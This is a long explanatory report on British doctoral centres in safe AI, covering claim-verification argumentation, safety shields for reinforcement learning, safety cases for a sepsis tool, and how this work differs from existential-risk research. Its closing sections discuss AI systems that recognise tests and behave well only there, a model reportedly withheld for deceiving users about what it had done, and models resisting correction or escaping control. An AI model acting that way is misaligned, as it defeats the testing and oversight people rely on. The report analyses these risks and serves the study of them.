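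Most real arguments are only partly convincing, so some methods give each one a starting score between 0 and 1. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula in which the final strength of an argument with a single attacker is its starting score multiplied by one minus the attacker's strength.

In this example, A has a starting score of 0.6, B 0.8 and C 0.9. With only A and B, the strength of A is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12, so a system that requires at least 0.5 refuses the mortgage. When the applicant adds C, the strength of B falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 and the strength of A rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.08), or about 0.55, so the system approves the mortgage. The applicant's evidence has to be fairly convincing, though, because the system would still refuse if C's score were much below 0.8.

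The applicant can see which argument decided the result, add evidence against it and know in advance which way the result can move. Freedman and colleagues call this contestability, and they prove that their formula has it because strengthening an argument for a claim can never weaken the claim. Users have much less reason to trust a system if they cannot act on its explanations.

The method needs arguments and scores as input, and Freedman and colleagues use a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to supply them. Freedman was a student at the centre, and the paper acknowledges the centre's grant, EP/S023356/1. The language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores both, and the formula calculates the verdict. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70.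 The formula gave the claim a score of 0.75, so the system correctly judged it true. The same language model had answered "false" when the researchers asked it directly.

They tested the method on 500 claims from each of three collections, which covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. They somewhat generously describe its accuracy as comparable to that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The version with one argument for and one against each claim, and an estimated starting score for the claim, was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting in four of the 22 combinations of language model and collection, equally accurate in one and less accurate in 17. Most of the shortfalls were five percentage points or less, but the largest was ten.

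Losing a few points of accuracy may be acceptable if people can challenge the decision. But the explanation goes back only as far as the arguments. A user can inspect the formula and see that a score of 0.85 decided the result, but not why the language model produced that score. The scores still depend on the kind of system whose shortcomings symbolic AI was supposed to make up for.

### What the students work on

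Students at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI study a wider range of subjects than the centre's emphasis on symbolic AI suggests. One page of the centre's website describes the projects of 12 students, and at least seven concern neural networks or other systems that learn.

Some of these projects are closely related to verification. Atri Vivek Sharma studies how to verify machine-learning systems for safety-critical uses. Maria Stoica works on monitors that run alongside a neural network and detect unusual inputs or unexpected behaviour. Monitoring doesn't prove in advance how a network will behave, but it may be practical for a network that is too large to verify. In the warehouse, a monitor might stop the robot when the camera picks up something unlike anything in the training data.

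Other students work on fairness. Zoe Ann Evans investigates how robots that learn from rewards can perpetuate unfairness between groups of people. For example, a robot might learn to serve the people it meets most often and do badly with everyone else. According to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, Mackenzie Jorgensen presented *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts* at a major AI conference in 2022. As the title suggests, a system can satisfy a formal definition of fairness and still leave people worse off, a problem that verification alone cannot solve.

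The centre also reported work on values and ethics that year. Jazon Szabo contributed to a paper on combining quantitative and qualitative reasoning to align AI with human values. Some values, such as the cost of a delivery, are easy to express as numbers, while others, such as respect for privacy, are easier to express as rankings or rules. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli presented a paper on classifying the patterns of argument people use in ethical reasoning.

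Lennart Wachowiak, another student, works on robots that explain themselves. A separate paper, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), shows why explicit models help with this. A belief-desire-intention robot keeps an explicit record of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plans it has adopted. The researchers asked people about several scenarios in which a robot helps clean a kitchen. They wanted explanations more when the robot's action surprised them, and they preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances.

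The researchers then wrote one algorithm to identify surprising actions and another to build the explanation from the robot's record. A robot controlled by a neural network has no such record, so an explanation has to be reconstructed afterwards and may be wrong. The researchers have not yet tested their explanations on physical robots.

### Do symbolic methods suit modern AI?

The obvious objection to the centre's approach is that most of the AI people now worry about is not symbolic. Language models and image generators learn from data, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. The centre specialises in proving things about explicit models, so it may be training experts in the systems that least need them.

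The team at King's and Imperial responded to this problem in its unsuccessful STaR-AI bid. In the outline that UKRI published, the team conceded that data-driven AI had advanced significantly but argued that its safety was harder to analyse. It therefore planned to teach students hybrid systems, which use each approach to make up for the weaknesses of the other. Black makes the same case for hybrids and adds that they might use less energy, because they could need less training on large datasets.

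This is a reasonable plan for training people, but it does not show that hybrids work. Research on shielding is a better test because shielding combines a learned system with a symbolic safety rule. Francesco Belardinelli, a member of the STaR-AI team, has worked on shielding at Imperial with Alexander Goodall. A 2024 paper in the same line of research, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, acknowledges the centre's grant.

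Shielding applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A warehouse robot might learn fast routes this way, but it could injure people while learning to avoid them. A shield is a separate component that checks each action the robot is about to take and blocks or replaces it if it is too dangerous. Engineers can then focus their safety analysis on the shield and leave the robot's route learning almost unrestricted.

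A traditional shield needs an explicit model of the surroundings, like the five states above. It works well when the engineers know the surroundings or the safety rule is simple. Reinforcement learning is most useful when the engineers do not know the surroundings, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds in those cases.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept a strict safety guarantee by assuming that the engineers know the relevant probabilities. Their method calculates, for each state, the lowest achievable chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The shield then keeps the robot's choices within an overall limit on risk.

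Suppose the limit is 5%. One route has a 10% chance of leading to a spot where even the most careful robot faces a 30% risk, and otherwise it leads somewhere with no risk at all. The total is 3%, so the shield allows the route. If the chance of reaching the bad spot were 20%, the total would be 6% and the robot could not simply take that route. (The full method also lets it choose at random between riskier and safer actions if the average stays within the limit.)

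The guarantee holds while the robot is learning as well as afterwards, and the shield works with standard learning algorithms. But the engineers must know how likely each action is to lead to each state, at least where safety is concerned. In a warehouse with people in it, they would have to estimate those probabilities.

Another shielding method, *ProSh* (2025), doesn't need a known model. The robot learns to estimate how risky each action is, and the guarantee depends on how accurate these estimates are. They are likely to be least accurate early in training, and the researchers suggest an extra safety margin that adapts as the estimates improve. Their theory focuses on settings where the same action always has the same effect, which excludes most places with people in them.

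*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) brings these situations into one framework. Its method can enforce rules about single states and rules about sequences of events, such as "never enter the aisle unless you have checked it since the last worker went by". The method turns the rule into a small machine that keeps track of the relevant history, then adds the machine's memory to the description of the robot's current state. Breaking the rule then means reaching a state marked unsafe, as in the warehouse example.

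The system learns two ways of behaving, one for pursuing the reward and a backup only for staying safe. At each step, the shield lets the system pursue the reward if the backup could still keep the risk below a small limit afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The limits for all steps add up to no more than the total risk the engineer will accept, so a 1,000-step task with a total limit of 1% could have a limit of 0.001% per step.

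The strength of the guarantee depends on what the engineers know. If they know the exact probabilities, it applies from the start of training. If they estimate the probabilities from data, it becomes statistical. If they skip the model and have the system learn the risks directly, they can prove only that it will eventually learn them correctly, which gives little assurance to people in the aisle on the first day.

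Most of this theory is for problems small enough to list every state in a table. For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine their method with DreamerV3, a system that learns to simulate its surroundings. They report that this reliably reduces safety violations. But any guarantee depends on the learned simulation being well calibrated, so the engineer is again relying on a large learned component, as with the warehouse camera.

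The hybrid approach works, but its strongest guarantees are for small or well-understood settings. Somebody also has to define in advance what counts as unsafe. That is feasible for a robot in an aisle but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same answer about medicines might help one person and harm another.

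## What does the York centre mean by the safety of AI?

The York centre considers an AI system safe only for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's makers must justify that judgement before anyone relies on the system, and keep the justification up to date as long as people use it. Engineers call this work safety assurance. The justification can include test results, staff training, a plan for switching the system off, or a proof like the one about the warehouse robot.

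### A tradition from aircraft and power stations

York's approach comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, railway signals, nuclear plants and some medical devices. If these systems fail, they could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers in these industries judge a product's safety in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) points out that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory.

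They also don't rely on testing alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that an aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because the test aircraft didn't crash. All three authors work at the York centre, which Ibrahim Habli directs.

The safety case brings these decisions together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The regulator usually sets a goal and leaves the company to show how it will meet that goal. This approach suits new technology, which has no detailed rules yet, but it relies heavily on the quality of the company's argument.

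"Acceptably" matters because no useful system is free of risk. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A hospital that left out a cheap alarm would have trouble defending the decision, but it probably wouldn't need to hire a second doctor to prevent one minor injury in a century.

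### A safety case for a sepsis tool

The University of York recommends that applicants read a 2021 paper by Yan Jia and colleagues on designing machine learning for sepsis treatment with safety in mind. The example below has the same subject but is fictional and much simpler.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors in intensive care may give drugs called vasopressors to raise it. Suppose a tool learns from past patients' records to predict how each possible dose would affect a patient's blood pressure over the next hour. It then recommends a dose, which a doctor accepts or rejects.

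The safety team starts by identifying what could go wrong. In the standard vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is one that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Here, the drug is a hazard and the hazardous event is a sudden, unnecessary jump in the dose, which could push the patient's blood pressure dangerously high or disturb the heartbeat.

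Next, the team writes down its main claim, which is that the tool is acceptably safe for recommending hourly vasopressor doses to adults with sepsis in this intensive care unit, as long as a doctor approves each dose. The claim does not cover children, patients in an ambulance, or a version that controls the pump by itself.

The team then argues that a harmful jump would have to get past several defences, and that the hospital would notice if those defences weakened. The argument breaks down into four smaller claims, each with its own evidence and gaps.

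| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely recommends a harmful jump | Tests on the records of 3,000 patients that the developers had not used | Past doctors gave larger doses to sicker patients, so the records may mislead the tool about what a dose does |
| The software holds back any large jump until a doctor confirms it | Tests with deliberately extreme recommendations | Some patients need a large increase quickly, and a delay could harm them |
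| The doctor would reject a bad recommendation | An exercise in which 20 doctors used the tool on simulated patients | The doctors knew that somebody was watching, and a tired doctor at 4 a.m. might just click "accept" |
| The hospital would notice if the tool got worse | A monthly review of doses, rejected recommendations and deaths | Many patients with sepsis die even with good treatment, so bad advice may be hard to spot |

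The team also has to explain why its evidence supports the claim, including why the 3,000 test patients resemble the ones the hospital will treat next year and why the exercise is relevant to a busy night shift. Feakins and colleagues criticise one safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose kind, for attaching evidence directly to a claim without this explanation.

The gap in the second row is a new hazard that the team created while dealing with the first. To close the gap, the team might let the doctor confirm a large increase with a single tap, then check whether this makes careless confirmation more likely. The team keeps a hazard log, which lists the known hazards and what people are doing about each one.

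Some risk remains, and someone with the authority to accept it must either do so or pay for more protection. In the National Health Service (NHS), the clinical-safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a safety case and a hazard log for health software, according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025).

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The first claim in the table is the hardest to support because it concerns the part of the system that learned from data. York researchers have published a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) for this part. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for producing the evidence and reusable patterns for the argument.

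The method has six stages, which engineers carry out alongside the development of the component:

1. Scoping. The engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system and work out which of them the learned component has to meet. The hospital's software can hold back large jumps, so the component's main job is to predict blood pressure accurately.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this job into something measurable. For instance, they might require a prediction within five units of the true blood pressure for 95% of patients, and nearly the same accuracy when a sensor reading is missing.
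3. Data. They decide what data the component needs, collect it, and explain why it is relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. Records with hardly any patients over 80 would be a poor basis for a tool that will treat many of them. The engineers also keep some records away from the developers.
4. Learning. The developers choose a type of model, train it, test it and record the reasons for their choices. They might prefer a slightly less accurate model if it copes better with missing readings.
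5. Verification. People with enough independence from the developers check the trained model against the safety requirements, using the records that the developers have never seen. They can also use formal proofs where these are feasible.
6. Deployment. The engineers put the component into the hospital's software and test the two together in realistic conditions. They also decide what should happen when the component makes an error or receives unfamiliar data.

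*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and its robustness, which is how well it copes with variations in its input. The method does not specify whether 95% is good enough, so the engineers have to work that out from the hazard and the other defences.

Following the method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component that recognises pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake, and reports that the process produced 34 separate items of safety evidence. Those items cover a single component with a fairly narrow job, and the rest of the car needs its own safety work.

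AMLAS came out of a longer programme at York, now called the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the foundation is funding this work with a £13.9 million grant that runs from 2017 to 2028. The programme's researchers have contributed to a draft British standard for checking AI in healthcare. The doctoral centre therefore began with a method, a research group and industry contacts that a new team would have needed years to build.

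The method covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and stop training it before people use it. It does not cover a tool that keeps learning from each new patient.

### Why a good safety case goes out of date

The York centre's original title referred to "lifelong" safety assurance, and the bid that UKRI published gives three reasons why a system that is safe at first may not stay safe. Developers retrain the system, or it keeps learning by itself. Its users change their behaviour as they get to know it. The organisation around it changes too, often by giving the system more responsibility.

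All of this could happen to the sepsis tool even if the original safety case had no mistakes. The hospital retrains the tool on recent patients, and the new version handles some unusual cases worse. After six months in which the tool has done well, the doctors stop checking its advice carefully. The hospital then starts using it on ordinary wards, where staff have less experience with vasopressors. Each of these changes weakens a different row of the table.

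Ordinary safety methods don't deal very well with systems that keep changing. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* notes that conventional clinical-safety methods assume a system whose logic is stable and repeatable. When the funders announced the centre, Habli said that existing safety methods meant there was no need to "reinvent the wheel", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*. That seems right about hazards, claims and evidence, but his centre exists partly because the old methods need substantial changes before they will work for such systems.

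The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* divides the centre's research into two themes. The first is the lifelong safety of AI, which includes safe retraining, monitoring, and "dynamic" safety cases that change with the system. A dynamic case for the sepsis tool might record that 10% of the test patients were over 80, compare this with the share among patients who arrive each week, and alert the safety team if that share reaches 30%.

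The other theme is the safety of AI that acts with increasing autonomy. Students study how people and AI can safely hand control to each other, and how people can oversee a system effectively and remain responsible for what it does. The themes overlap a good deal. For example, if a doctor gradually stops checking the system's recommendations, that is both a problem of human oversight and a change that happens after deployment.

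### Counting uses without a failure

A calculation shows how much evidence a team loses when a system changes. Suppose a group of hospitals has seen no failures from the sepsis tool so far and wants to claim that it gives harmful advice to fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. How many patients do the hospitals need to support that claim?

Let p be the chance of a failure for each patient. The chance of no failure is 1 − p for one patient and (1 − p)ⁿ for n patients in a row. The hospitals want n to be so large that a tool with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

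(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the answer is 2,995 patients. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation, here 3,000. If the tool fails once, the hospitals need about 4,700 patients in total to make the same claim.

Engineers use "95% confidence" here to mean that a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 patients would pass the test only one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance the tool is safe.

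The calculation also generously assumes that the patients resemble those the hospitals will treat later, and that each patient is a separate test of the tool. Twenty-four hourly recommendations for the same patient don't count as 24 tests. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure, which is difficult when the patients are already very ill.

Retraining resets the count because the formula assumes that p stays the same throughout. A new version may fail on patients whom the old version handled well, so the old record does not directly apply to it. If the hospitals use the tool on 20 new patients a day, they need 150 days to reach the 3,000 patients required to claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If the developers retrain it every 90 days, the hospitals use each version on only 1,800 patients, and a clean record can only support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 in 600,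 however many years they use the tool.

The developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on stored records, which may take only minutes. This is worth doing, but the records come from past patients and can't show how today's doctors will react to the new recommendations. The test also becomes less informative if the developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same records. They could instead argue that the new version differs so little from the old one that some of the earlier evidence still counts, but they would need evidence for that claim too.

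Very rare disasters are even harder to rule out. A tool that killed 1 patient in 5,000 would have a 55% chance of treating 3,000 patients without killing anyone. To show that a tool fails less than once in 10 million uses, a team needs about 30 million uses without a failure. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year. If it used an AI tool once per flight, it would need about 12 years without a failure or a change to the tool to show this.

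Engineers therefore need other reasons to believe that a disaster is unlikely, such as defences that do not rely on the model. If the tool recommends a harmful jump for 1 patient in 1,000, and the limit in the hospital's software independently fails to stop 1 harmful jump in 1,000, both fail for only 1 patient in a million. The hospitals can test the tool and the limit separately, with thousands of cases instead of millions.

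But independence is a strong assumption. If the tool and the software use the same faulty blood-pressure reading, both may fail at once. The safety case has to include an explanation of why that won't happen, and a count of successful uses, however high, isn't enough by itself.

### Why lawyers and sociologists study safety

Engineers can estimate how often the sepsis tool will harm somebody, but they can't tell from the estimate whether that is acceptable. Suppose the tool saves ten patients for every one it harms, and the one it harms would have recovered without it. Philosophers can help work out whether a hospital may accept that harm, and whether the doctor who followed the tool's advice is to blame. Habli works with philosophers on what safety means, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*.

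Economics matters to safety because money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another. Cynthia Iglesias Urrutia, a health economist on the centre's team, evaluates medical devices. Her methods could help a hospital decide whether paying for a second check on every dose would prevent more harm than spending the same money elsewhere.

Lawyers have to settle who compensates the injured patient. Phillip Morgan, who leads the centre's legal training, studies how the law of negligence and similar wrongs is affected when AI replaces human decision-makers. If courts hold only the doctor responsible, for instance, the tool's developer has less reason to improve it. York also wants students to study how the law distributes the risks and benefits of AI between different groups, according to its advertisement *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). York placed the advertisement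 specifically for law applicants in May 2025, months after the main application deadline, which suggests that it had not yet found as many suitable lawyers as it wanted.

Sociologists study who benefits from AI and who gets left behind. Jenn Chubb, a member of the centre's team from the sociology department, also wants people to ask whether they need AI at all in places that do not yet use it. This question is useful because a safety case starts with a proposed use of AI and does not have to compare it with leaving things as they are.

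Students' work reflects this mix. On the technical side, Poppy Fynes, who is based at the centre, co-authored *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about getting a train's vision system to recognise the points along a known route where it has to make a decision. Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling, supported the work, and the train drivers' union ASLEF co-operated with it.

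On the non-technical side, Prenika Anand came to study AI and ageism as part of the first cohort. She had earlier examined whether digital health technology prevents social isolation among older people, as she explains in the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024). Her subject could also matter to the sepsis tool, because high average accuracy could hide poor advice for the oldest patients.

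### Sixty students and 35 partners

York planned to recruit 60 students, 12 a year for five years, across computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics, according to the University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*. The first group started in September 2024, and the centre opened applications in November 2025 for entry in September 2026. If each intake met its target, the centre now has about 36 students.

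The centre had 35 confirmed partners, according to the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance*. They include Jaguar Land Rover, the defence companies Thales and BAE Systems, Bradford's hospitals, a law firm and an insurer. Several regulators are also partners, including the Health and Safety Executive and the agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Students can therefore meet people who write safety cases as well as those who judge them.

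NATS shows why a company might take part. It expects to use more AI to support its air traffic controllers, for example to predict conflicts between aircraft, and must assure the safety of such a tool before putting it into service. It had already worked with York for about five years, including on a prototype in which AI and controllers work as a team. Sarah Dow, a research manager at NATS, says the company shares the centre's interest in both safety assurance and human-centred AI.

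None of York's 35 partners is a large company that develops general-purpose AI models, whereas Edinburgh's language-processing centre listed several. York's partners mostly buy AI, build it into other products or regulate it. They can give students realistic problems in hospitals, cars and control rooms, but probably can't show them much about how the most capable models are made.

### Can a safety case become paperwork?

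The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to go into service. They may start with the conclusion that it is safe and collect only supporting evidence. Engineers call the result "paper safety".

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

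Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing one harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks. They say the team should begin with the hazards, record what it did about each one throughout development, and explain how the evidence supports the claims so that others can challenge them. They consider a document written at the end to justify a decision already made to be a bad safety case.

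This is a fair reply, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write a bad safety case. A hospital that has paid for the sepsis tool would still find it easier to leave the last column of the table empty. Independent checks, such as the separate verification in AMLAS or a regulator's review, help only if the reviewers have the time and knowledge to find what is missing. AMLAS could even make omissions harder to find, because 34 items of evidence can look thorough even if nobody has thought carefully about them.

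One proposed remedy was to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. In 2008 the safety engineer Tim Kelly made another familiar complaint, that safety cases become "shelf-ware" that nobody opens after approval. York's work on dynamic safety cases is a more promising answer, because a case that raises an alarm when its assumptions fail is harder to ignore.

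Feakins and colleagues explain how a good safety case should work, but they do not measure whether systems with one have fewer accidents. This would be difficult to measure because the industries that use safety cases also have inspectors, accident investigations and decades of experience, any of which might explain a good safety record.

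## How does this differ from a concern with existential risk?

At York, a system is safe if it is acceptably unlikely to cause harm in a stated use. People concerned with existential risk ask whether any AI system could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. A safety engineer would treat a sepsis tool that kills one patient in 5,000 as a serious failure, while somebody worried only about extinction could ignore it. But the engineer would have trouble assessing a general-purpose model that might help a terrorist start a pandemic, because the model has no single stated use to analyse.

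The two concerns differ on five points.

| | Safe and trustworthy AI, as the British centres study it | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm | Any unacceptable harm, from a wrong dose to an unfair refusal of a mortgage | Extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss |
| Which system | Usually one system with a known job, such as recognising pedestrians | The most capable general-purpose systems, including ones that nobody has built yet |
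| What causes the harm | Faults, poor data, changing surroundings, people who stop checking | A system that pursues goals nobody intended, or people who use a very capable system to do enormous damage |
| What counts as evidence | Tests, proofs, records of use, accident reports | Tests for dangerous abilities, experiments on present models, arguments about future ones |
| When the work must be ready | Before people start using the system, with updates for as long as they use it | Before anyone builds a system that could cause the catastrophe |

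The columns slightly exaggerate the contrast. For instance, York's students also work on human oversight, which people would need for a very capable system too.

### What the Future of Life Institute counts

The Future of Life Institute's fellowships support two kinds of research. One is research on how AI is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and what other research could prevent it. The other is technical research that could help with "reducing the existential risk posed by highly impactful AI technology to extremely low levels". A fellow might, for example, look for ways to give AI systems objectives that don't reward them for deceiving their overseers or gathering huge resources.

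The purpose of the research matters more than its method. Verification of machine-learning systems counts to the extent that it helps people work out whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. Work to prevent collisions between autonomous vehicles, or racial discrimination in software that predicts reoffending, doesn't automatically count. The institute considers such work valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship, unless it is part of a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk.

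Two students could therefore prove the same theorem about a neural network and only one of them would meet the definition, so it is hard to count how many places at public centres qualify. The definition also gives applicants a reason to add a page about extinction to work they would have done anyway, though requiring a coherent plan presumably excludes the weakest attempts.

Researchers on both sides have noticed the overlap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for people already worried about existential risk, notes that many of the relevant principles have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and expresses the hope that this will lead to collaboration.

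The University of York gives applicants an optional reading list that includes "Unsolved Problems in ML [machine learning] Safety", by Hendrycks and colleagues, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often cite both. The list also includes papers on assurance, on whether AI could be a legal person, and on the sociology of AI. Applicants can therefore read some of the alignment literature before they arrive, although we can't tell from the list what they go on to study.

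### Upstream and downstream

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of York describe the divide from the engineers' side. Downstream safety, their own tradition, deals with a system where people use it. Upstream safety examines what a general-purpose model can do, apart from any particular use, such as whether it can explain how to make a bomb or evade human control.

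Upstream safety is broader than existential safety, since it also covers harms such as faked videos of politicians. But most of the AI catastrophes that people fear would involve the sort of general capability that upstream researchers test for.

The York researchers think that testing capabilities can't replace analysis in context. They give an example from the car industry, where a standard allows engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. In the researchers' experience, this is difficult even for an electric motor, because one manufacturer might put a motor on every wheel, another might use a single motor for the rear axle, and the engineers have to consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

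The example also counts against York's own approach. If engineers must analyse a general-purpose model in every setting where people might use it, they will never finish. McDermid, Jia and Habli admit that classical safety analysis, which is mostly manual, can't keep up with the number of applications or the pace of change, and they call for tools to automate it.

The two concerns overlap in what car engineers call the safety of the intended function. Engineers used to assume that a system was safe as long as it worked as intended, so they looked mainly for failures. With autonomous systems, they also have to ask whether the intended behaviour is safe. Developers of frontier models face a similar question, because a model can give accurate help with a bioweapon without malfunctioning.

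Upstream researchers could also borrow the idea of a common mode failure, in which two systems fail in the same way at the same time. If a developer trains two models on the same data and uses one to check the other, the checker may miss the mistakes it is meant to catch.

The two traditions are much further apart on failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. In the evaluations of frontier models that the York researchers had seen by early 2025, attempts to get around a model's safeguards could succeed tens of per cent of the time. The researchers add that nobody can say how bad this is without knowing the context, which seems right, since tricking a model into designing a virus is far more dangerous than tricking it into writing a rude poem.

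To connect the two, the researchers suggest translating general weaknesses of AI into specific hazards. For example, AI systems often do badly in conditions unlike their training. If a driverless car were trained in France and then used in Germany, an engineer would ask which road signs differ, and whether any are smaller, which would make the camera recognise them later. The researchers call this idea speculative.

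It would also do little about the dangers that worry people most. A model that copies itself or escapes its developer's control isn't confined to a particular setting, such as a road or hospital, in which engineers could analyse it. The York researchers compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines around it. They say engineers still need a systematic way to explore how far the damage from AI could spread.

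They conclude that upstream safety is a tributary of downstream safety but also "a river in its own right". They propose that existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries, such as shipping, while a national AI regulator handles direct uses of general-purpose models and failures that could hit many industries at once.

### How much safety research is about extinction?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that people have come to see AI safety as being about existential risk, and that this does harm. It may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who don't believe predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

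One review searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers to find out what safety researchers work on. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened.

The search found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field. This left 383, about 14% of the total.

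They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that resist correction or rewrite themselves, and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Other groups also contain work on alignment, so the size of the smallest group understates the amount of alignment work.

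The review shows that a large body of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what share of the field that research makes up. "Robust" is a very common word in machine learning, and searching for it brings in papers on noisy data whose writers might not consider their work AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people who worry about existential risk publish.

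Removing papers about one narrow field probably also excluded much of the work that York would recognise as its own, such as a safety study of a sepsis tool.

Counting papers can't show what researchers ought to study. The count would look much the same if nearly everyone worked on noisy images while an extinction risk grew. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that existential risk deserves continued research, but mainly argue that it shouldn't define the field. A publicly funded doctoral centre in language processing at Edinburgh supported Gyevnar's work, so this defence of a broad definition came partly from the British centres themselves.

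### Why assurance might fail on a general system

The safety case for the sepsis tool covered one use in one intensive care unit. People worried about existential risk object that a general-purpose system has no such limits. The same system may draft a letter, write software and operate a web browser, and nobody can list everything that could go wrong. A proof doesn't solve this problem, because someone must first specify the property to prove.

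Deception is an even bigger problem because it undermines testing. The earlier calculation, in which 3,000 patients without a failure supported a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, assumed that the tests resembled later use. Suppose instead that a system misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is then:

0.001 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.00001

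The system's chance of failing each test is 1 in 100,000, so its chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure is (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. An equally dangerous system that couldn't recognise tests would have only a 5% chance. To be equally confident of catching the first system, the testers would need about 300,000 tests, and they could work out that number only if they knew that the system recognises 99% of tests. If it recognises every test, no number of tests is enough.

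Some deception has already turned up in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. But OpenAI's tests caught this deception, so it wasn't the kind that defeats testing.

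A simpler objection concerns timing. Safety-critical industries have learned a great deal from accidents. The official review of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, for example, came after 14 people had died. Learning this way would be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would survive to carry out a review.

### Why engineers expect their methods to carry over

Lloyd's Register Foundation reported that Habli said "we don't need to reinvent the wheel" in answer to how safe people are from AI right now. He mentioned the everyday AI in robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers, grocery delivery robots and phones. His claim is easy to defend for machines like these, but he didn't say it would hold for a system more capable than its makers.

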